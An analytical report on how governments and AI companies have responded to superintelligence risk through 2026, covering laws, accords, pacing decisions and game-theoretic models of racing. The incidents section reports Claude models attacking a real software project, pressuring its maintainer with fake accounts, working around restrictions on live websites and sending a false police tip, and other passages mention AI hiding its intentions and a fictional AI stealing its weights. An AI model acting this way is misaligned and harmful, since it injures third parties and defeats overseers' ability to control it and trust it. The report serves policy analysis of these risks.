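Even these reactions may not last. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island closed for economic reasons in 2019, but in 2024 its owner announced plans to restart it to power Microsoft's data centres. Cappelen and colleagues concede that none of their examples has held back a technology for close to a thousand years, the timescale they have in mind for surviving AI.

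### Routine deaths and a misdirected response

Cars and polluting devices remain legal despite the deaths they cause, and Cappelen and colleagues observe that cars have even continued to get bigger. But governments have responded to these deaths. The United States adopted national safety standards for cars in 1966, and deaths per mile driven have since fallen by about three quarters. Londoners had put up with coal smoke for centuries when a few days of exceptionally thick smog killed thousands of them in December 1952. Parliament passed a Clean Air Act four years later.

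These responses reduced the harm while keeping the benefits of driving and heating. They worked through repeated correction, since a safety standard that failed one year could be made stricter the next. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that superintelligence would allow such corrections, so on their view the history of road safety gives little reason for optimism. It gives more to people who expect the main dangers to come from many smaller AI accidents.

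The response to the attacks of September 11, 2001 was faster and stronger. The United States began bombing Afghanistan less than a month later. By the end of November, Congress had expanded surveillance powers and created a federal agency for airport security. Airlines installed stronger cockpit doors, which directly addressed the hijackers' method. But the United States also invaded Iraq in March 2003, and the official commission on the attacks later found no evidence that Iraq had helped carry them out.

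The same shock led to both an inexpensive remedy and a long war against a largely unrelated target. The reaction was also stronger than the response to earlier warnings, including an August 2001 briefing to President George W. Bush about Osama bin Laden's wish to attack inside the United States. After an AI disaster, a government might similarly crack down on foreign companies or children's chatbots while other developers continued to train more powerful systems.

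### Which conditions apply to AI

People reacted most strongly to past disasters when acting protected them directly. Staying at home in 2020 immediately lowered a person's risk of catching COVID-19, and better cockpit doors protected the airline that installed them. Smaller AI failures also give people this incentive, since a bank whose AI agent loses money benefits at once by switching it off. But refusing to build superintelligence does little to protect a developer from a rival's system, so self-interest alone will not produce the same response.

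People also gave up a technology more readily when they had something to replace it with. Travellers had aeroplanes and utilities had coal and gas, but most drivers had no good substitute for a car. AI partly meets this condition, because existing systems can provide many of the benefits people want, so people would lose less if more powerful systems were forbidden. But a company or army that wants an advantage over its rivals will not see a weaker system as a substitute. Yudkowsky has compared AI to a nuclear device that produces more and more gold as its owner turns it up, until at some unknown setting it ignites the atmosphere.

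Timely information also mattered. During the pandemic, people used daily figures for cases and hospital admissions to judge how careful to be, and they adjusted within days. AI has no comparable measure of danger. Researchers can count incidents and test new models, but the results are unreliable if a system hides its intentions. This is perhaps the most serious difference between a pandemic and a misaligned superintelligence, because people can adjust their caution to the danger only if they can tell how great it is.

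Governments acted most easily where they already controlled something essential. American officials could restrict virus research by withdrawing grants, and nuclear regulators could refuse a licence. Private investors pay for most advanced AI, so withdrawing public money would achieve little, and most governments would need new laws to stop a company from training a model. But the most powerful systems require specialised chips from a few suppliers. Controlling those chips might let governments act quickly if they set up the controls before an emergency.

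A fast reaction to a danger may not last. Governments imposed COVID-19 lockdowns within weeks and lifted them when the danger seemed to have passed. A comparable panic could shut down a particular AI system in days, but a ban on superintelligence would have to last until somebody knew how to build it safely. The 2014 pause on virus research ended after three years in which no disaster had renewed concern about the risks.

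## How companies and governments have responded to AI risk so far

Companies and governments have started to respond to the danger from advanced AI, which provides some direct evidence of how well they do it. Most of it dates from 2026.

An adequate response to superintelligence would meet four conditions. It would be binding, so that a developer couldn't drop it when it became expensive. It would cover every developer close to being able to build a superintelligence, wherever they work. It would take effect before the point of no return. And it would lower the risk that a superintelligence kills everyone or takes permanent control. A strict law against deepfakes could meet the first three conditions without lowering that risk. A response that fails to meet a condition may still be useful, since governments can later make a voluntary test compulsory. But it is reasonable to expect institutions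 to prevent the disaster only if a response, or a combination of responses, meets all four.

### What was in place when AI proved the Riemann hypothesis

In December 2025, Kraus disputed how the world responds to AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's takeover story. The story's AI, Sable, can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unsolved since 1859. Yet it meets no real safety testing or regulation, and when intelligence agencies detect its cyberattacks, they blame human hackers. Kraus called these assumptions unrealistic even in 2025, and "seriously implausible" in a world whose AI had reached Sable's level.

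Less than a year later, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge announced the proof on November 20, 2026, after working on it with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) says that Alpöge used a model Anthropic had not released.

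Kraus was right about testing. AI companies were testing their models for dangerous abilities and deceptive behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was running its own tests. Outside evaluators had also begun working inside Anthropic with roughly the same access as employees. Two weeks before the proof, the evaluator METR had published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Unlike the intelligence agencies in the story, investigators had traced several attacks to AI agents.

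The evidence from regulation is more mixed. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law is binding and covers the leading American companies. But the state cannot use it to stop a company from training or releasing a model, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027.

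Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue and order it to withdraw a model from the European market. The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists loss of control among the risks that developers must assess. The Act applies to foreign companies only if they put a model on the European market, and lawyers dispute how far it covers models that a company keeps for itself, as Anthropic did with the model that proved the Riemann hypothesis.

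The United States had no federal law of this kind, but it had a voluntary agreement with the leading companies, and the Trump administration was informally vetting advanced models before their release. So Kraus's expectation came partly true. The world did not ignore such an AI, but the country that built it had no law requiring permission to train it.

Kraus also assumed that the world would keep changing while AI improved, but AI improved faster than most people expected. Forecasters interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem, one of a famous set that includes the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. Institutions that might have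 had nine years to prepare for such a system had almost no time to do so.

The proof does not show that AI had matched Sable's other abilities, which include stealing its own weights, running companies' computers and starting a plague. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, points out that AI became superhuman at research before it could act independently across the real world, and considers this order lucky for safety. Williams likewise raises the possibility that an AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky replied to the news by comparing it to a company making a million tons of partly enriched uranium. The company has not made a bomb, but its process might soon produce one. He expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that people can reliably test, including the design of better AI.

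If Snider is right, it may be too early for the fuller regulation Kraus expected. Kraus's claim would then have passed only an easy test, and the harder test would come when an AI has both mathematical ability and Sable's independence.

### Incidents and what followed

In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and turned off the model's safeguards against hacking. It reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that the attack did no harm. It then replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Anthropic also published an assessment, calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

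In October, Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. In most cases, it met a restriction and worked around it when it should have stopped. Fortune reported that one Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

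The institute and Anthropic investigated and published what they found, rather than simply retraining the model and moving on, as Yudkowsky and Soares say AI companies do. But replaying a scenario mainly shows when a model misbehaves, which is only a first step towards knowing why. The suspension took effect at once and should prevent similar accidents during tests, but it does not apply to other companies, Anthropic can reverse it, and it does not change what a model would do once it is back online.

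The incidents had produced no new federal law by early December. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, does not expect incidents of this size to be enough to produce one. He recommends lobbying the federal government for a pause or severe slowdown only after an incident about ten times as serious as the 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Until then, he thinks campaigners have better prospects with AI companies and California.

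### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic has since slowed some of its own work. In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In late November, he announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft.

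The company paused pretraining for six weeks and gave up some of its lead, though no incident had prompted it to. This is better evidence for the optimists than a forced response would be. The announcement, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

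Anthropic's six weeks without pretraining may delay dangerous capabilities very little, however. The AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, estimated a median delay of only 2 to 3 days. Anthropic loses much less than six weeks of progress because its other research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) adds that the group's model probably underestimates the delay slightly.

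That estimate covers only when dangerous abilities will arrive. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, or to fix a flaw in its alignment methods, the risk could fall even if those abilities arrive on nearly the same date. Outsiders will need to know what the company changed before they can judge whether the risk fell.

Anthropic also promised to try a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model more capable than any before it, the company will not use that model to improve the abilities of later ones. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that the law limit this process for every leading company, initially with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

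Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence (ASI). They estimated that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new model, but it is still short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, whereas the 60-day rule would provide about a third of a year.

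The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likens Anthropic's offer to slowing to 85, and says the driver ought to stop. Amodei rejects stopping as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks people can build AI safely, and that authoritarian countries must not build it first.

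A reader of StanislavKrym's post thought critics were overlooking other steps that involve sacrifice, such as moving a significant number of Anthropic's researchers from improving models to safety work. But all of these steps are voluntary and apply to one company, whose rivals may use the time to catch up. Anthropic's support for binding rules has also been uneven. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than a bill already before Congress, and thought the draft might even make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market.

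### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. No Chinese company took part.

The accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Auditors can find that a company has ignored its own safety rules, but the accord by itself gives them no power to stop the company. The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Its SI Force, a body that works on superintelligence, has already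 followed up on one commitment by giving leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress was slower to act. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, published a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have required audits and incident reports from the largest developers. By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

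By early December there were three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a considerable change from June.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
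|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Power to block a model, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before any release | Government safety standards, with power to block a model |
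| Limits on the pace of progress | No | No | The government may set them |
| Formal Republican support | No | No | One member |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to having all four marks. It would require testing before a company used a model internally, so it would cover a system like the one that proved the Riemann hypothesis. It would also let the government limit how fast AI abilities grow and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would effectively let the government ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. But the act is only a discussion draft, and American law has limited reach over Chinese developers.

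The bill's timetable is a serious weakness. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. The emergency power may therefore be the most important part of the bill. Officials would have to use it well before the evaluators and standards that could guide their decisions were fully in place.

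None of the three is likely to become law in its present form before 2027. A new Congress meets in January, and supporters of any bill that has not passed by then must reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks this could end the deadlock but notes that the White House may be unreceptive. Congress would need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override a veto.

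### International statements

American law cannot cover every relevant developer, and the international response is much less developed. On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk.

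The United States and China are the right participants for talks on AI, since the leading developers are there. In September the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. When Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in November, he said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The American Treasury Secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. Even a written agreement on this would do little about superintelligence, because a company could build it without any military decision.

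The incident channel could still be useful. If an AI escaped from a laboratory in one country and attacked computers in the other, officials could use the channel to explain that the attack was not deliberate. That would lower the risk of war, and it might let both governments learn from the incident.

On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. His appeal is the broadest of these efforts, but so far it is only a request. One year would be remarkably quick compared with the slow progress of the Pandemic Agreement.

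### Whether the response can come in time

When Amodei wrote *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026, he thought powerful AI might be only a year or two away and that Congress could take several years to act. In October, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected artificial general intelligence within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal. His co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of a minimal version before 2028 at about 65%. These forecasts are for AI that roughly matches people, a lower standard than superintelligence.

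Some forecasters expect superintelligence itself almost as soon. Jurkovic suggests that the median arrival date may be early 2028 if nobody slows development. On that view, a pause or severe slowdown within 6 to 12 months may be necessary to avoid catastrophe in many cases where the leading company has not solved alignment. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. The article also describes many sceptics and notes that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

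If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on the first day of the new session, in January 2027, most of its measures would start in July 2028. If the median date for superintelligence is early 2028, they would more likely than not come too late. If superintelligence arrives at the end of 2030, they would have been in force for almost two and a half years, or about a year and a half if the bill passed a year later.

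These dates also affect each other. Jurkovic's forecast assumes no slowdown, so an effective emergency order or a long waiting period would push the date back and give the remaining measures more time. But the point of no return could come before superintelligence, so a law that took effect a month before superintelligence might still be too late.

Developers have a commercial reason to predict rapid progress, because such predictions attract investors and staff. But companies that hope to avoid regulation have reason to play down how soon their systems will become dangerous. Forecasts can also be much too slow, as they were for the Riemann hypothesis. A government that waits for experts to agree on a date would be betting that those who expect more time are right.

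### Early steps or too little

On a hopeful reading of this record, institutions are building the capacity to act. A year ago, few outsiders could see how AI was changing research inside a leading company. Now evaluators work inside one, developers face a deadline to hire auditors, California receives reports on internal risks, and the US and Chinese governments have a channel for incidents. If a clearer warning comes, governments will not have to start from nothing, as Wilkinson and colleagues wanted. Hashim and colleagues add that politicians have moved from vague concern to detailed bills within a few months.

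On a less hopeful reading, companies and governments have mostly chosen measures that require little sacrifice. They agreed to inspections more readily than to limits. The one company that delayed pretraining may have gained a few days, and Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals for the whole industry were received coolly outside Anthropic. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. The American and Chinese governments have announced nothing close to such an agreement.

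Weak measures could even make strong ones less likely. A government that has signed an accord may think it has dealt with the problem, and Hashim warned that Anthropic's draft bill could forestall stronger regulation later. Stronger bills followed the FRONTIER Act within months, which is some evidence against this worry, but those bills have not yet come to a vote.

The evidence so far is consistent with institutions building real capacity and with their measures being mostly for show, because the same audit could be a first step or a substitute for one. It counts against the strongest form of the claim that institutions are sleepwalking into the risk, but it does not show that their response will be adequate, since no measure in force in December 2026 had all four marks. If the capacity is real, an auditor or official who finds a serious fault in 2027 should be able to make a company hold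 back a profitable model, and competitors should face the same rule. If the measures are mostly for show, the company will publish the finding and release the model anyway.

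## How the incentives to race could change

A developer can believe that advanced AI might kill everyone and still build it. The developer gets much of the profit and influence if the system works, but everyone suffers if it goes wrong. A developer that stops while its rivals continue gives up the gains and still faces the danger from their systems. Cappelen and colleagues therefore think a ban could fail even if every developer agreed that powerful AI was too risky.

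AI developers stand to gain a great deal. Quartz reports that Amodei called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap" in a January 2026 essay. A reader of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, added that for an individual leader, superintelligence could mean living almost forever instead of dying of old age. Amodei also gives less selfish reasons, arguing that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits and leave it to authoritarian countries. The strength of these motives depends on how much developers expect to gain, how dangerous they think AI is and what they expect their rivals to do. Any of these could change before someone builds superintelligence.

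### How competition reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

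A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival's AI works, a team gets 1 − *e*. The number *e*, called enmity, is 0 if the team does not care who wins and 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large *μ* means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and his co-authors then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. If *n* teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each chooses

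*s* = *μ* / (*en*), or 1 if this is greater than 1

At this level of safety, a team that takes slightly fewer precautions improves its chance of winning just enough to offset the higher risk of disaster if it wins. With *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, two teams take every precaution, but five teams choose *s* = 0.4, which leaves a 60% risk of disaster.

Knowing more about capabilities can increase the danger. For two teams with the same values of *e* and *μ*, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each also knows the other's. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety to catch up, and a leader does the same to stay ahead when it sees a rival close behind. Halving the enmity lowers the 33% risk to 19% and the 42% risk to 23%.

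The order of those two figures can also reverse. With *e* = 0.2 and *μ* = 0.5, so that teams hardly mind losing but precautions slow them a lot, the risk is 72% if each team knows only its own capability and 35% if both know everything.

In this model the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They found that public information is safer than private information unless small leads decide the race, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less. Their historical example is the Manhattan Project, in which the United States developed the atomic bomb while unsure of Germany's progress. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

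The leading American AI companies are close to one another in the race, and StanislavKrym quotes Amodei's estimate that their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Whether the companies' knowing this is dangerous depends on how much a lead of a few months is worth.

### A game between two developers

A simpler game shows when developers could agree to stop. Suppose that each of two developers either races or stops, and that there is a probability *p* of catastrophe if at least one of them races. A catastrophe costs each developer 20. If there is none, a developer that races alone gains 10, and two that race gain 5 each on average. If both stop, each gets 3 from the AI they already have. The average payoffs are

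- both stop: 3 each
- one races alone: 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p* for the racer and −20*p* for the other
- both race: 5(1 − *p*) − 20*p* each

| Risk of catastrophe | Both stop | Race alone | Both race | Stop while the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 8.5 | 3.75 | −1 |
| 15% | 3 | 5.5 | 1.25 | −3 |
| 40% | 3 | −2 | −5 | −8 |

Below a risk of 8%, both developers would rather race than stop together. Between 8% and about 23%, they face a prisoner's dilemma: both would gain by stopping together, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Above 23%, a developer that expects its rival to stop will stop too, so an agreement to stop is stable.

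But mutual racing also remains stable. If the rival is racing, a developer that joins in gets 5(1 − *p*) more than one that stops, which is a gain at any risk below 100%. Even developers who are terrified of AI could therefore race because each expects the other to.

If *q* is the chance that the rival will stop, then above the 23% threshold it pays to stop when

*q* > (5 − 5*p*) / (25*p* − 2)

A developer has to be at least 88% confident that its rival will stop if the risk is 25%, but only 38% confident if the risk is 40%. As developers become more afraid, an agreement first becomes possible and then requires less trust, but they may still not reach one.

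*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* derives a similar threshold. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, an agreement to pause is stable once the risk exceeds 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. When losing to a rival is worse, the threshold stays the same, but each side needs more confidence in the other. In the game above, if a rival's safe victory lowers the loser's payoff by 5, an agreement is still stable from a risk of 23%, but the confidence needed at a risk of 40% rises from 38% to 47%.

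Katzke and Futerman (2024) likewise call the race between countries a trust dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead models it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country that pauses alone always becomes less secure. But its formula for security includes only the country's own AI capability and its rival's, not the risk of catastrophe, so no amount of danger could make a pause worthwhile in the model. The formula may describe how some governments think, but it does not show that governments worried about extinction would have to race.

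### When stopping alone helps

In the worked game, one racer creates as much danger as two. If instead one racer creates a risk of 30% and a second raises it above 44%, each developer does better by stopping, whether or not its rival stops.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found another way this could happen. In their model, two companies choose how fast to improve their AI while safety research advances steadily. A disaster becomes possible when the more capable company gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, the companies race. Either racing or keeping pace with safety research can be stable if the danger is moderate, but constant racing is no longer stable if it is high, while keeping pace still is.

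Racing stops being stable because the leader can slow down alone and make everyone safer until its rival catches up. Slowing down is more useful to a company with a long lead than to one whose rival is a few weeks behind. It may also come too late. If safety research has already fallen far behind, the leader would lose so much by waiting for it that the company would keep racing even under the more cautious strategy.

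*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race between two countries, assuming that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Its formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable between equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all race if losing control of AI would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. A country would pause alone only if losing control were about nine times as bad as winning would be good. But a country that pauses in this model can still win the race, so the nine-times figure fits a careful slowdown better than a complete halt.

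### Agreeing on the danger

A shared estimate of the danger would change *p*, which affects every payoff except the one for both stopping. The estimate has to be shared because one sceptic is enough to prevent an agreement. Suppose one developer puts the risk at 40% and the other at 5%. The second expects 8.5 from racing alone and 3 from an agreement to stop, so it races. The first then races too, because it expects −5 from racing and −8 from stopping.

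Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. In the worked game, a developer that was the only one to keep such a promise would be worse off than one that broke it. The promise would be easier to keep if rivals had reached the same conclusion from evidence they trusted. But a company in second place may suspect that the leader is issuing warnings to keep it there.

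Views have converged somewhat. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call to slow down, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the American government to help develop the tools for a slowdown. In a February 2026 Pew poll cited in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly.

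Roussel and colleagues think governments have also become more worried since 2023. One of their examples is President Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, but Trump revoked it in January 2025, so official concern can fall.

Progress in safety research could make racing either more or less tempting. In the worked game, lowering the risk from 25% to 15% makes racing tempting again, which breaks a stable agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, progress has the opposite effect, because companies that keep pace with safety research can move faster when it speeds up, so they give up less by not racing. This suggests that an agreement would last longer if it let AI advance as safety improved than if it banned all progress indefinitely.

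### Verifying limits on AI chips

Verification reduces the expected payoff from cheating. Suppose two developers agree to stop at a risk of 15%, where secretly racing has a payoff of 5.5 and keeping the agreement has a payoff of 3. If inspectors can detect cheating in time and reduce its payoff to 0, cheating has a lower expected payoff than keeping the agreement once the chance of detection exceeds about 45%. Verification also makes each developer more confident that the other has stopped, which would help even at risks where neither would want to race if the other stopped.

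Specialised chips are the most promising thing to inspect because they are scarce and extremely hard to manufacture. Cappelen and colleagues describe proposals to monitor these chips so that suppliers could restrict how buyers use them anywhere in the world. A stricter version would ban producing any chip powerful enough to train a dangerous model. Either approach would still allow research on less powerful systems.

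Chip records might show that a company was running a large computation without showing whether it was training a new model or serving customers. Partly for this reason, Amodei wants evaluators inside companies, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators could check what a computation was for and whether researchers had found a way to do more with fewer chips.

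Quick detection is important because an agreement may rest on the threat of a renewed race. Fudenberg and Koh show that companies can sustain restraint if each threatens to race permanently once the other breaks the agreement. The threat works less well if a company can hide its best model for months, because it can build a large lead before its rival responds. At moderate levels of danger, restraint collapses if companies can hide their models for longer than a certain time.

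*Racing to the Precipice* finds that teams are safest when they know nothing about each other, but its teams choose their precautions once and cannot respond to a rival that cuts corners. Companies that watch each other over time can use what they learn to enforce a promise. Inspectors could reduce the remaining danger of sharing information by reporting whether a company had kept to the agreed limits without revealing how capable its models were.

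### Making developers pay for harm

Liability makes racing less profitable. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies find it easier to hold back if they bear some of society's losses. No court could collect damages after human extinction, so liability has to discourage racing through damages for smaller accidents, or through insurers that charge more for dangerous projects.

Suppose that each racer expects to pay 4 in damages for smaller accidents. Racing alone then has a payoff of 6 − 30*p*, so an agreement to stop becomes stable at a risk of 10% instead of 23%. Mutual racing has a payoff of 1 − 25*p*. Above a risk of 20%, this is worse than stopping alone, so each developer stops regardless of what its rival does. Liability can therefore remove the mistrust that remains when fear is the only deterrent.

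Liability works less well if the courts cannot reach a foreign rival. If both developers put the risk at 25%, holding one liable is still enough to stop both. The liable developer stops whatever its rival does, and the rival then gets 3 from stopping and 2.5 from racing alone. But if the foreign developer puts the risk at 15%, it gets 5.5 from racing alone, so it races and takes the lead because the liable developer has stopped. Liability may also have little effect on a company that would go bankrupt before paying for a very large accident.

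### Customers, staff and investors

Public pressure could reduce the gains from racing or make stopping more rewarding. Amodei says this already happens through recruitment. He asks people who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This is one chief executive's account of his own company, and a rival can copy a safety test more easily than it can give up its next model.

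Slowing down might suit AI companies. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race to build the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. In the worked game, if companies could earn 5 instead of 3 from existing models when both stop, an agreement would be stable at a risk of 17% or more. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect established companies from competition. That would hurt customers, but it would also give those companies a reason to support a slowdown.

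Spending commitments have the opposite effect. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue and a $567 million operating loss in the third quarter. The company had also committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is more than 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so Anthropic has to keep growing fast to afford it. If such commitments reduced the payoff from stopping together from 3 to 0, the threshold for a stable agreement would rise from 23% to 33%.

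AI shares fell sharply on November 5, and Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. If money becomes harder to raise, companies may train fewer very large models. But a company short of money could also release a model sooner or spend less on testing it. A fall in share prices will not reliably make AI safer unless customers or lenders reward safer companies.

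### The United States and China

Opponents of a halt often argue that China would carry on. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful". Roussel and colleagues cite a similar argument from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which pointed out that the head of Alibaba had announced a plan to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The objection is strong against an American halt that China does not match, but weaker against an agreement in which both countries stop and can check on each other.

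American policy in 2026 has mostly prioritized keeping the country's lead in AI. In May, Trump cancelled the signing of an AI executive order because he disliked the text. Newsday reports that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to cooperate on safety.

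A leader who fears a catastrophe would be likely to make an appeal like Xi's, but so would one whose country is behind and would benefit if the front-runner slowed down. An offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres would be better evidence of such fear, because a government that planned to cheat would have reason to keep inspectors out.

The United States also tightened its export limits on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Amodei favours keeping such limits while seeking an agreement with China. A longer American lead could make restraint safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a country far behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up, provided the rivalry is only moderately hostile.

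Roussel and colleagues describe a situation in which the leading country pauses and the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. US limits on chip exports could encourage China to make its own chips, which foreign inspectors would find harder to track. The limits help an agreement most if the United States is willing to relax them in return for inspections.

### How far the comparison with nuclear weapons goes

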